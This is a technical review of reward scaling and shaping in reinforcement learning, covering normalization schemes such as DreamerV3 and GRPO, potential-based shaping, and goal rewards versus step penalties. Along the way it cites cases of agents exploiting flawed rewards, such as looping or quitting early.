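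The benefit was clearer when a single agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent using Pop-Art with unclipped rewards reached a median of 101% of human performance, while the same agent without Pop-Art stayed close to 0%. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents mostly replaced Pop-Art with a function that compresses large values.

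### How DreamerV3 normalizes returns

DreamerV3 uses a fixed entropy weight of 0.0003 for every task, so it has to bring the returns to a similar scale. It measures their range S, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a batch, and smooths S over time. It then divides each advantage by

max(1, S)

Setting the divisor S from percentiles keeps a few exceptional episodes from shrinking the advantages of all the others. It also keeps the advantages of rare successes large. If only 1% of returns include a large prize, those returns lie above the 95th percentile and don't increase S.

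The lower limit of 1 matters when rewards are sparse. Before the agent finds any reward, all returns are close to zero, and the differences between them are mostly critic error. If two actions are equally good but an error makes one look better by 0.0001, the formula from the previous example, with an entropy weight of 0.0003, gives that action a probability of 58%, so the agent keeps trying both. If the agent instead divides returns by their range, and that range is 0.0002, the difference becomes 0.5. The favored action's probability rises to almost 100%, and the agent stops exploring because of an error. Hafner and colleagues give this as the reason that dividing by the standard deviation can fail when rewards are sparse.

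DreamerV3 scales large returns down but never scales small ones up, so an agent whose only reward in a task is 0.0001 will barely prefer behavior that earns it.

With one set of training settings, DreamerV3 did better than specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human examples or a training curriculum. These results don't show how much the normalization helped, because many other parts of the system could have contributed to them.

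### Tests of reward scaling

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added several of DreamerV3's techniques to PPO in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. They tested the techniques on 57 Atari games and on 35 simulated control tasks whose returns already lie between 0 and 1,000.

On Atari with clipped rewards, PPO performed about as well with the techniques as without them. Without clipping, ordinary PPO did much worse. The techniques recovered most of that loss, but simple reward clipping still did slightly better than the full set. On the control tasks, the techniques didn't help and sometimes hurt. The most useful technique by far was *symlog*, which makes the critic predict sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1) instead of the return x. A return of 1,000 becomes 6.9, while returns near zero barely change. Percentile scaling helped slightly with unclipped rewards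 and hurt slightly with clipped ones.

Osband and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly. They multiplied the rewards in five simple tasks, including recognizing digits and balancing a pole, by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, with four runs at each scale. DQN did quite well across these scales. In a separate comparison of optimizers, DQN handled changes in scale particularly badly with plain gradient descent instead of Adam or RMSProp. Most of the tasks need little exploration, so the tests measure whether an agent can still learn at a different scale, not whether it would still find a strategy that incurs penalties.

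### Shifting rewards to encourage exploration

Adding a constant to every reward can change how an agent learns even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. In a never-ending task with γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.01 from every reward lowers all true values by 1. If a Q-learning agent's estimates start at zero, they are now 1 higher relative to the true values. The estimate for an action falls when the agent tries it, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero, so the agent moves on to those. With a positive shift, actions the agent has tried soon look better than untried ones, so it sticks with them.

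In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) tested DQN on a task where a car has to climb a hill and on four grid-world tasks. DQN explored better when they subtracted 0.5 from every reward.

Sun and colleagues also tested random network distillation, a well-known novelty bonus that rewards the agent for reaching states where one network can't yet predict the output of another. The usual bonus, which is positive, made DQN worse on every task. Every state is new at the start of training, so the bonus acts as a positive shift. When they subtracted 1 from the bonus so that it was never positive, the agent did better than ordinary DQN, and subtracting 1.5 worked better still. They point out that an agent has to visit a state before it can receive a novelty bonus there, whereas optimistic estimates attract it to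 the state before the first visit.

In experiments where the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded data and couldn't test its estimates, a positive reward shift improved performance and a negative shift made it worse. Sun and colleagues offer no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

If the episode can end, shifting the rewards may also change the best policy. In the corridor, an agent whose estimates start at zero leaves the coin for the untried forward step only if the shift subtracts more than 1, making the coin worth less than zero. But subtracting more than 0.95 already makes the coin a better choice than going forward. Starting all the estimates at 10 would encourage the same exploration without changing the rewards. Potential-based shaping is also equivalent to changing the initial estimates.

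These results apply to value-based methods. In a policy-gradient method, an accurate critic includes the constant in its estimates, so the constant cancels out of the advantage if all episodes have the same length.

Language models can react to a constant shift in rewards even without training. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose repeatedly among three actions and reported the rewards in the prompt. The average rewards were 75, 50 and 25 in one version, and −25, −50 and −75 in another, which subtracted 100 from each. The models explored more when the rewards were negative, though the effect was limited for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The size of the rewards had no clear effect. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models evaluate rewards relative to a scale learned from text. They ran each condition only 10 or 20 times.

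### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any change in reward scale but also affects how much weight rare successes get. The table shows the advantage of a correct answer in a group of eight answers, with and without this division.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
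| 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.38 |

Dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantage of a single success but only doubles the advantages in an evenly split group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general rule that, for a question with success rate p, the division multiplies the weight of any improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at both 1% and 99%, so the division boosts questions that the model has almost mastered as much as those it rarely solves.

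Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation gives more relative weight to groups with nearly uniform results, but evenly split groups still count most. When the sizes of all eight advantages are added up, a group with one success has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group without the division and 66% with it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the formula "shouts loudest" about questions that are almost decided, which is true of individual advantages but not of whole groups.

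GRPO's boost for rare successes also has limits. In a group of eight, a correct answer's advantage can't exceed 2.65, whereas the true mean and standard deviation would give about 32 if the model solves the question once in 1,000 attempts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to very hard questions and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds that the division amplifies random noise in the updates most when the rewards for a question vary little.

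A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and also changes how the method accounts for answer length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared it with standard GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of the test problems in two runs, while standard GRPO solved 52.6%. The two Dr. GRPO runs differ by 1.5 percentage points, so their gains of 0.3 and 1.8 points over standard GRPO could be due to chance.

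Unlike DreamerV3, GRPO has no lower limit on the number it divides rewards by. If seven answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the better answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. This matters when the reward includes partial credit or a small bonus.

### Format and correctness rewards in ToolRL

Many designers reward a language model both for using the right output format and for getting the answer right. The format is much easier to learn. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, studied how to balance the two when training models to call software tools. In their original design, correct formatting earned 1 point and the tool calls earned between −3 and 3, with partial credit for the right tool and the right inputs. They compared this with three alternatives:

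- **Equal maximum:** the tool calls earned between −1 and 1, so both parts had a maximum of 1.
- **Two-stage:** training used the equal-maximum rewards for 30 steps, then raised the correctness range to ±3 and cut the format reward to 0.5.
- **Gradual:** both parts started with a range of ±2, and correctness slowly grew to ±3 while format shrank to ±1.

| Overall accuracy on a tool-use test | Original | Equal maximum | Two-stage | Gradual |
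|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.2% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 44.1% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Reducing the correctness reward hurt all three models, especially the smallest. With equal maximums, when none of the available tools was suitable, that model recognized this only 16% of the time, down from 56%. Its scores on several other parts of the test barely changed.

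Qian and colleagues conclude that gradual changes in reward scale work better than sudden ones, but their two designs also differed in the final balance between rewards. By the end of training, the correctness range was 12 times the format range in the two-stage design and 3 times in the gradual one, which could also explain the difference in results.

Reducing the format reward also has a limited effect under GRPO. Qian and colleagues used groups of four answers. If all four have the same correctness score and only one has the right format, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the format reward is 1 or 0.01. The relative size of the two rewards matters only when correctness also varies within the group.

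### When one task's gradients dominate

Tasks can influence training unequally even when their rewards are on the same scale. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on several tasks at once. They sampled the tasks equally often and measured the size of each task's gradients.

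In a mixture of programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In a mixture of three mathematics tasks, the squared length of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the other tasks' gradients. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long, as if arithmetic had a step size up to 5.7 times as large.

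Larger gradients didn't mean the model was learning more. Programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic improved the least in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, in one case from 69.7% to 66.0%.

This imbalance is separate from ray interference, which depends on the direction of the gradients. But if two tasks conflict, the one with larger gradients will harm the other more. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the imbalance by differences in rewards, advantages or response length, and left a remedy to future work.

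## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while riding toward the goal and lost none while riding away.

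The bonus was a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding reward during training to guide the agent. A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to reward progress without letting the agent gain extra reward from such loops.

### Potential-based shaping

The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For each step from s to s′, the agent receives the task's own reward plus

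F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns the agent extra reward, and moving back reduces its reward. By the theorem, exactly the same policies are optimal with or without the extra reward, for any choice of Φ.

To prove it, add up the discounted extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum is

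γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer removes it by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal too.

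Suppose the corridor has no ten-step limit and γ is 0.99. A plain progress bonus gives a reward of 1 for every forward step and no penalty for a backward step. In the potential-based version, a cell's potential is its distance from the start, or zero once the episode has ended.

| Behavior | No shaping | Plain bonus | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk straight to the prize | 9.14 | 18.70 | 9.14 |
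| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.25 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, pacing back and forth is worth far more than the prize. With potential-based shaping, the forward step earns 0.99 and the backward step loses 1, which is discounted to 0.99 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns no net bonus. An agent that walks to the prize earns between 0.91 and 0.99 in extra reward on each of the first nine steps, then loses 9 on the tenth.

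Even with a much smaller plain bonus of 0.21 per forward step, an agent standing next to the prize gets more reward by pacing forever than by taking it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary "unless further assumptions are made" about the task, because any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, a plain bonus of 0.1 per forward step leaves the walk to the prize as the best policy, but the designer has to know the layout, the prize and the discount factor to be sure of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

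### Why the final state needs a potential of zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of what happens otherwise. One final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent moves to one of them from a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1, even though it gives no reward of its own.

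The potential has to be zero wherever the episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. In the corridor with its ten-step limit, an agent that wanders and ends up in cell 8 would otherwise keep 7.2 in extra reward, making wandering better than taking the coin. Cell 8 can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last step, which doesn't solve the problem because the states just before the end can have the same difference in potential.

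With several agents, a nonzero final potential can create a new equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player game that Grześ analyzes, a large enough potential on an ending with a reward of −10 gives both players a reason to go there.

### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives only the task's reward, but each of its initial estimates Q(s, a) is higher by Φ(s). The shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

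r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the unshaped agent's correction. Given the same experience, the two agents make the same corrections, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. The two agents behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on the differences between the actions' estimates, including the one Q-learning usually follows.

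Potential-based shaping therefore changes what a Q-learning agent tries first, but with enough exploration, later corrections remove the effect of the starting estimates. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. Suppose an agent in the ten-step corridor starts with those values, uses a step size of 1, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and treats the time limit as an interruption rather than an outcome to learn from. It tries each backward step at most once, because trying it lowers its estimate below the one for going forward. There are ten such steps, so the agent reaches the prize by its eleventh episode, while an agent moving at random needs about a thousand episodes.

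Designers rarely know the optimal values, but a rough estimate may be easy to find. In one of the grid worlds that Ng and colleagues used, each step gave a reward of -1 and moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and set the potential to minus that estimate.

A poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially. The potential's scale also affects how long the agent takes to find the best policy, though it doesn't change which policy is best. With a potential of 1 per cell in the corridor, the first forward step raises the estimate for "forward" to at most 0.99, just below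 the coin's 1, so the agent may go back to the coin.

### What shaping does to a policy gradient

A policy gradient depends on advantages, which potential-based shaping doesn't change. Shaping lowers both the average return from a state s and the average return after each action in s by Φ(s), so the difference between them stays the same. If the training method uses the exact averages, the policy gradient is the same with shaping as without it.

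In the corridor, the advantage of a random agent's first forward step stays at −0.24 whatever potential the designer chooses. Potential-based shaping therefore can't by itself stop an agent from dropping a strategy it hasn't mastered.

Any benefit has to come from how training estimates the advantages. Suppose the critic initially predicts zero everywhere and the method estimates an action's advantage from a single step:

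r + γ C(s′) − C(s)

Here C is the critic's prediction and r includes any shaping. Without shaping, the estimate is 1 for taking the coin and 0 for stepping forward. With the optimal values as the potential, it is −8.14 for taking the coin and still 0 for stepping forward, so training discourages taking the coin. As the critic learns the true returns of the current policy, it also learns to predict the shaping, and its prediction cancels the shaping. Shaping therefore guides the agent only while the critic is wrong, so the agent has to use that guidance early.

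In methods that use the return of the whole episode, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return that follows each state, which reduces noise if Φ(s) is close to the average return from that state. Standard GRPO doesn't get this benefit. All answers to a question start from the same state, so without discounting, shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes this change.

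### A test on a simulated humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared potential-based and direct shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid robot. The robot had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. Three shaping terms scored how upright the robot was, how close its body was to a height of 0.60 meters, and how well it positioned its leg joints. Direct shaping added these scores to the reward at every step, while potential-based shaping added their change from one step to the next.

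They trained the robot with PPO, ten times with each method and ten times without shaping. To keep the comparison fair, they measured only the original reward. All three methods reached similar results. Potential-based shaping was slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher reward. Its results also varied less across runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 without shaping.

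Direct and potential-based shaping differed most clearly when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the weights. With large weights on direct shaping, the robot earned the shaping reward but ran less well. The term for staying upright did the most harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

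Jeon and colleagues didn't use the exact formula, because they found that discounting the potential made training unstable. One drawback of the exact formula is that it can penalize progress when potentials are large. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 200 to 201 gives an extra reward of −1.01. They instead paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which gives up the guarantee. The departure is small, though, since

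Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

At γ = 0.99, this is potential-based shaping plus direct shaping at 1% of its strength.

### The case for direct shaping

Jeon and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping where possible, but acknowledge that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping. With direct shaping, engineers can tune the reward weights until the robot behaves well. The proof that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged is limited reassurance when training rarely finds that policy.

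A direct reward can also express something the designer wants in the final behavior. In the humanoid test, the robot's average height was 0.596 meters with direct shaping and 0.639 meters with potential-based shaping. If the designer wants a height of 0.60 meters, the reward for it belongs in the task, and potential-based shaping is the wrong choice because it guarantees that the reward won't affect the best policy. That guarantee is useful if the height is only a hint to help the robot learn to run, because the robot can abandon the hint once it learns a better way.

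The guarantee is most valuable when a designer can't foresee how an agent might exploit a bonus, as with the bicycle. But it covers only the added reward. If riding in circles is already the best policy under the original reward, potential-based shaping won't change that.

### Learning the potential during training

*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential. The agent learns a model of its environment and plans by imagining short sequences of actions. If no imagined sequence reaches the goal, a model that correctly predicts zero reward gives the planner no basis for choosing among them. Shaping gives higher scores to sequences that move toward states from which the agent expects to succeed.

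When successes are rare, average value estimates are close to zero almost everywhere and barely guide the agent. SLOPE therefore makes its estimates optimistic by weighting underestimates by 0.55 and overestimates by 0.45. It also starts from a few demonstrations, which provide examples of success before the agent has any of its own.

Li and colleagues tested SLOPE on a real robot arm rewarded only for completing its task. They compared it with MoDem, which also learns from demonstrations, and DEMO³, which adds rewards for hand-defined stages. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts after about an hour of training.

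| Method | Press a button | Push a cube | Grasp a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDem | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| DEMO³ | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

In simulation, removing the potential and the optimism made SLOPE much worse, while removing its other training improvements made little difference. Multiplying the potential by more than 1 also hurt performance, even though scaling a fixed potential can't change the best policy.

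SLOPE's potential changes as the agent learns, so Li and colleagues prove only that each fixed snapshot of the potential preserves the best policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods whose rewards adapt during training. Researchers don't yet know how fast such a reward can change without destabilizing the learner.

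### ARMS and the oscillating agents

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) learns a replacement reward instead of a potential. Like the SORS method that Devidze built on, it copies only the original reward's ranking of behavior. If the two rewards rank every possible sequence identically and actions have predictable results, they have the same optimal policies. Abboud and Gal extend this result to groups of agents. The result requires identical rankings, but a reward learned from samples matches the original ranking only approximately.

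The researchers tested ARMS on agents that had to reach a series of goals in a crowded grid without blocking one another. Each agent originally received a reward of 0.01 whenever it stepped onto a marked point along its planned route. To make the reward sparse, the researchers accumulated it and gave it to the agents every 20 steps. With 16 agents, the total reward was about 2,160 with ARMS, compared with 1,310 with a hand-made potential based on distance and 1,210 without shaping.

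Yet the 16 agents trained with ARMS hardly ever reached their goals, together reaching about one goal every two episodes of 256 steps. Abboud and Gal explain that agents can step back and forth, collecting the small reward about half the time. As in the bicycle example, the original reward function rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, and a learned reward that preserves the original reward's ranking also has this flaw.

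Training made the problem worse because ARMS learned its reward from the agents' repetitive behavior and then reinforced that behavior. Raising the weight on exploration from 0.023 to 0.35 increased the number of goals to about eight per episode. With eight agents and a different training method, the same change barely helped. The throughput figures cover only ARMS, so they don't show whether the other rewards led to the same oscillation.

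### When the learned guide is wrong

A designer can also use a vision-language model, which compares images or video with text, to score how well the agent's recent behavior matches an instruction such as "climb the ladder". The agent receives that score as extra reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that such rewards often made agents perform worse.

The researchers ran their tests in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the grid world Minigrid and the survival game Crafter. The table compares one of these guides, Pixl2R, with a novelty bonus. BiMI is the researchers' proposed correction.

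| Reward added to the task's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Pixl2R roughly halved the scores in Minigrid and Crafter. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. The guides gave high scores to behavior that completed only part of an instruction, followed the steps in the wrong order or did the opposite of the instruction.

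Huang and colleagues then deliberately added errors to a guide that otherwise gave the correct subgoals. In one version they removed some of the correct rewards, and in another they added one-time rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations. The wrong rewards did more damage because they encouraged the agent to go somewhere else, while a missing reward only left it to find that part of the route without help.

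BiMI gives a reward of at most 1, and only once, when the match with the instruction exceeds a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the model appears to recognize too often. As a result, BiMI gives fewer wrong rewards but misses more correct ones. It helped considerably in Minigrid, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* when combined with the novelty bonus. In Crafter, every version with Pixl2R still scored well below an agent with no guide.

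These guides used their scores directly as rewards. If they had used the scores as potentials, the agent would have lost the reward it got for falling off a cliff once the episode ended. A wrong potential could still have led the agent to the cliff at first and wasted much of its training.

### Advice that fades away

People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a score. Dynamic potential-based advice was designed to convert any such advice into a potential during training. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the method doesn't preserve the best policy, contrary to its inventors' claim.

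The mistake involves potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. A potential that depends only on the state lowers the values of all actions in that state equally. One that also depends on the action lowers them by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. The original method added back only the potential's initial value, which was zero, even though the potential kept changing.

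Behboudian and colleagues showed this in a four-cell grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the advice was good.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the rewards unchanged. The agent learns one set of estimates from the task's reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions using the sum of the two, with the weight on the advice falling steadily from 1 to 0. The advice therefore influences which actions the agent tries early on without entering its estimates of the task's reward. PIES sped up learning with good advice in a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task, and it still found the best policy in the four-cell grid when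 the advice was bad.

The researchers chose how quickly to fade the advice by testing several settings. In the four-cell grid, the best settings were 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to run similar tests. Fading is also riskier with a policy gradient, where the advice would shape the policy itself. If bad advice has already made the hard strategy very unlikely, removing the advice doesn't bring that strategy back.

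## Goal bonuses, subgoal rewards and step penalties

Many designers use simpler methods than a potential or a learned guide. They reward the agent at the goal, penalize it for every step, or add a bonus at each milestone. If actions have predictable results and the episode ends only at the goal, the shortest route is best under either a reward of 1 at the goal or a penalty of 1 per step until the goal. But the two schemes lead the agent to search differently and give it different reasons to stop trying.

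### Paying at the goal or charging for every step

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many steps Q-learning takes to find a goal when all its estimates start at zero. If the only reward is at the goal, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for each step, it grows only polynomially.

When the agent is rewarded only at the goal, all its value estimates stay at zero until the first success, so every action looks equally good and the agent moves at random.

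A penalty of 1 per step makes the zero starting estimates optimistic, just as subtracting a constant from every reward does, so the agent prefers untried actions. The estimate for moving to a state with an untried action is about −1, the estimate for moving to the state before it is about −2, and so on. The agent therefore tends to head for the nearest untried action.

Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe a world whose states form a numbered line. From each state, the agent can move one state forward or jump back to any earlier state. With 20 states, an agent that moves at random needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps on average to reach the end. An agent that tries every backward jump before the forward move, and returns by the shortest route each time, needs 1,330 steps. No method that starts without a map can guarantee fewer. Both this minimum and the worst case for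 Q-learning with step penalties grow in proportion to the cube of the number of states.

In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove that changing the initial value estimates instead of the rewards also makes the search polynomial. A step penalty, like other reward shifts, helps exploration in this way in value-based methods but not in policy-gradient methods.

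Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, tested step penalties with PPO on nine kinds of planning problem, including stacking blocks and transporting goods. With a reward based on how many subgoals the final state satisfied, the agent solved 40.4% of the problems without a step penalty and 39.1% with one. When they instead rewarded each change in the number of satisfied subgoals, it solved 39.5% without the penalty and 38.6% with it. With only three runs per design, these differences are too small to show that the penalty did harm, but there is no sign of the large benefit that Q-learning gets from step penalties.

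### Action gaps

The two rewards also differ in how clearly they separate good actions from bad ones. The *action gap* in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the gap is small, a small error in the agent's value estimates can make a worse action look best.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compares rewards between −1 and 1 on a line of 60 states, with the agent starting at one end, the goal at the other, and a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

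| Reward | At the goal | At every other state | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

The gap in value between walking straight to the goal and wasting one step first is smallest at the start, 59 steps from the goal. With the goal reward, walking straight there is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485, and wasting a step first lowers this to 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.0461, a gap of 0.0024. With the step penalty, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the walk, so the gap is that penalty's discounted value at the start, 0.0485. With both rewards, the gap is the sum of the two.

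The Q-learning agent learned about equally fast with the step penalty and with both rewards, and more slowly with the goal reward alone. The gap can't fully explain this difference, because a goal reward of 20 would produce about the same gap as the step penalty, but the agent would still wander at random until its first success.

### When the agent can quit

A step penalty gives the agent a reason to finish sooner, and finishing doesn't have to mean succeeding. Suppose a task takes 100 steps at a cost of 0.01 each, and the agent has a 30% chance of earning 1 at the end. Without discounting, an attempt is worth

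0.3 × 1 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.70

If the agent can quit at the start without penalty, quitting gives an expected return 0.70 higher than attempting the task. An agent that always succeeds gets the same return either way. For attempting the task to be better for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, the penalty has to be below 0.003 per step or the final reward above 3.33.

This can happen even without a "quit" action. If falling into a pit ends the episode, the agent can stop the penalties by falling in. The designer can prevent this by making early failure reduce the return by more than an attempt does, which here means by more than 0.70. Applying the step penalty for all 100 steps, whatever the agent does, also works.

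### Traps that don't end the episode

The opposite problem arises when the agent gets stuck and the episode continues. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) covers robots that could become trapped, for example by a staircase. It shows that if some plan is certain to reach the goal, an undiscounted step penalty guarantees that the plan with the highest expected reward also reaches it. Neither a discounted step penalty nor a discounted goal reward gives this guarantee.

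Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 30 steps or a shortcut of 10 steps with a 10% chance of getting trapped forever. Each step gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, being trapped has a return of −∞, so the safe route is better. At γ = 0.99, being trapped has a return of only −100. The safe route is then worth −26.0 and the shortcut −18.6, so the robot should risk the trap. Replacing the step penalty with a reward of 1 at the goal leads to the same choice at this discount, with values of 0.74 for the safe route and 0.81 for the shortcut.

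A time limit also weakens the guarantee. Without discounting, the shortcut is still better if the episode stops after 100 steps, because the trap's total penalty is then at most 100. The safe route is better only if the limit exceeds 210 steps.

### When a subgoal bonus becomes the whole strategy

A bonus partway through a long task gives the agent something to learn from before its first full success. Suppose the designer of the 100-step task above adds a one-time bonus of 0.5 at step 40. An agent that reliably gets that far loses 0.40 to penalties and comes out 0.10 ahead. Continuing adds another 0.60 in penalties for a 30% chance of a reward of 1, an average loss of 0.30, so the best plan is to take the bonus and quit. An agent that learns this plan has no reason to practice the last 60 steps.

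If the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, it may go in circles like the bicycle agent. A similar loop kept a boat in the racing game *CoastRunners* from finishing.

Sowerby and colleagues avoided such loops by making every reward before the goal negative. They placed 19 subgoals along their line of 60 states, one every three states. An agent standing on a subgoal received −0.7 instead of the usual −1, so it still lost reward by staying there. Q-learning was slower with these equal subgoal rewards than with none. It was faster when the subgoal rewards increased toward the goal.

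Sowerby and colleagues also gave every state its own reward. One such design worked well, but another, with an action gap close to zero, did much worse. Frequent rewards therefore don't guarantee fast learning. They calculated their good designs from the best policy and the exact effects of every action, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance.

### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, developed a rule that requires less knowledge. The designer sorts states into tiers from worst to best, and every state in a tier gives the same reward. For tiers 1 to k, the rewards must satisfy

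r₁ < r₂ / (1 − γ) < r₃ / (1 − γ)² < … < rₖ / (1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

At γ = 0.9, for example, five tiers could give rewards of −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0 per step. Staying forever in the tier just below the goal gives a discounted total of −1, which is higher than the −1.1 from a single step in the next tier down. The same holds for each pair of neighboring tiers, so the agent's best plan is to move up as soon as it can and avoid falling back.

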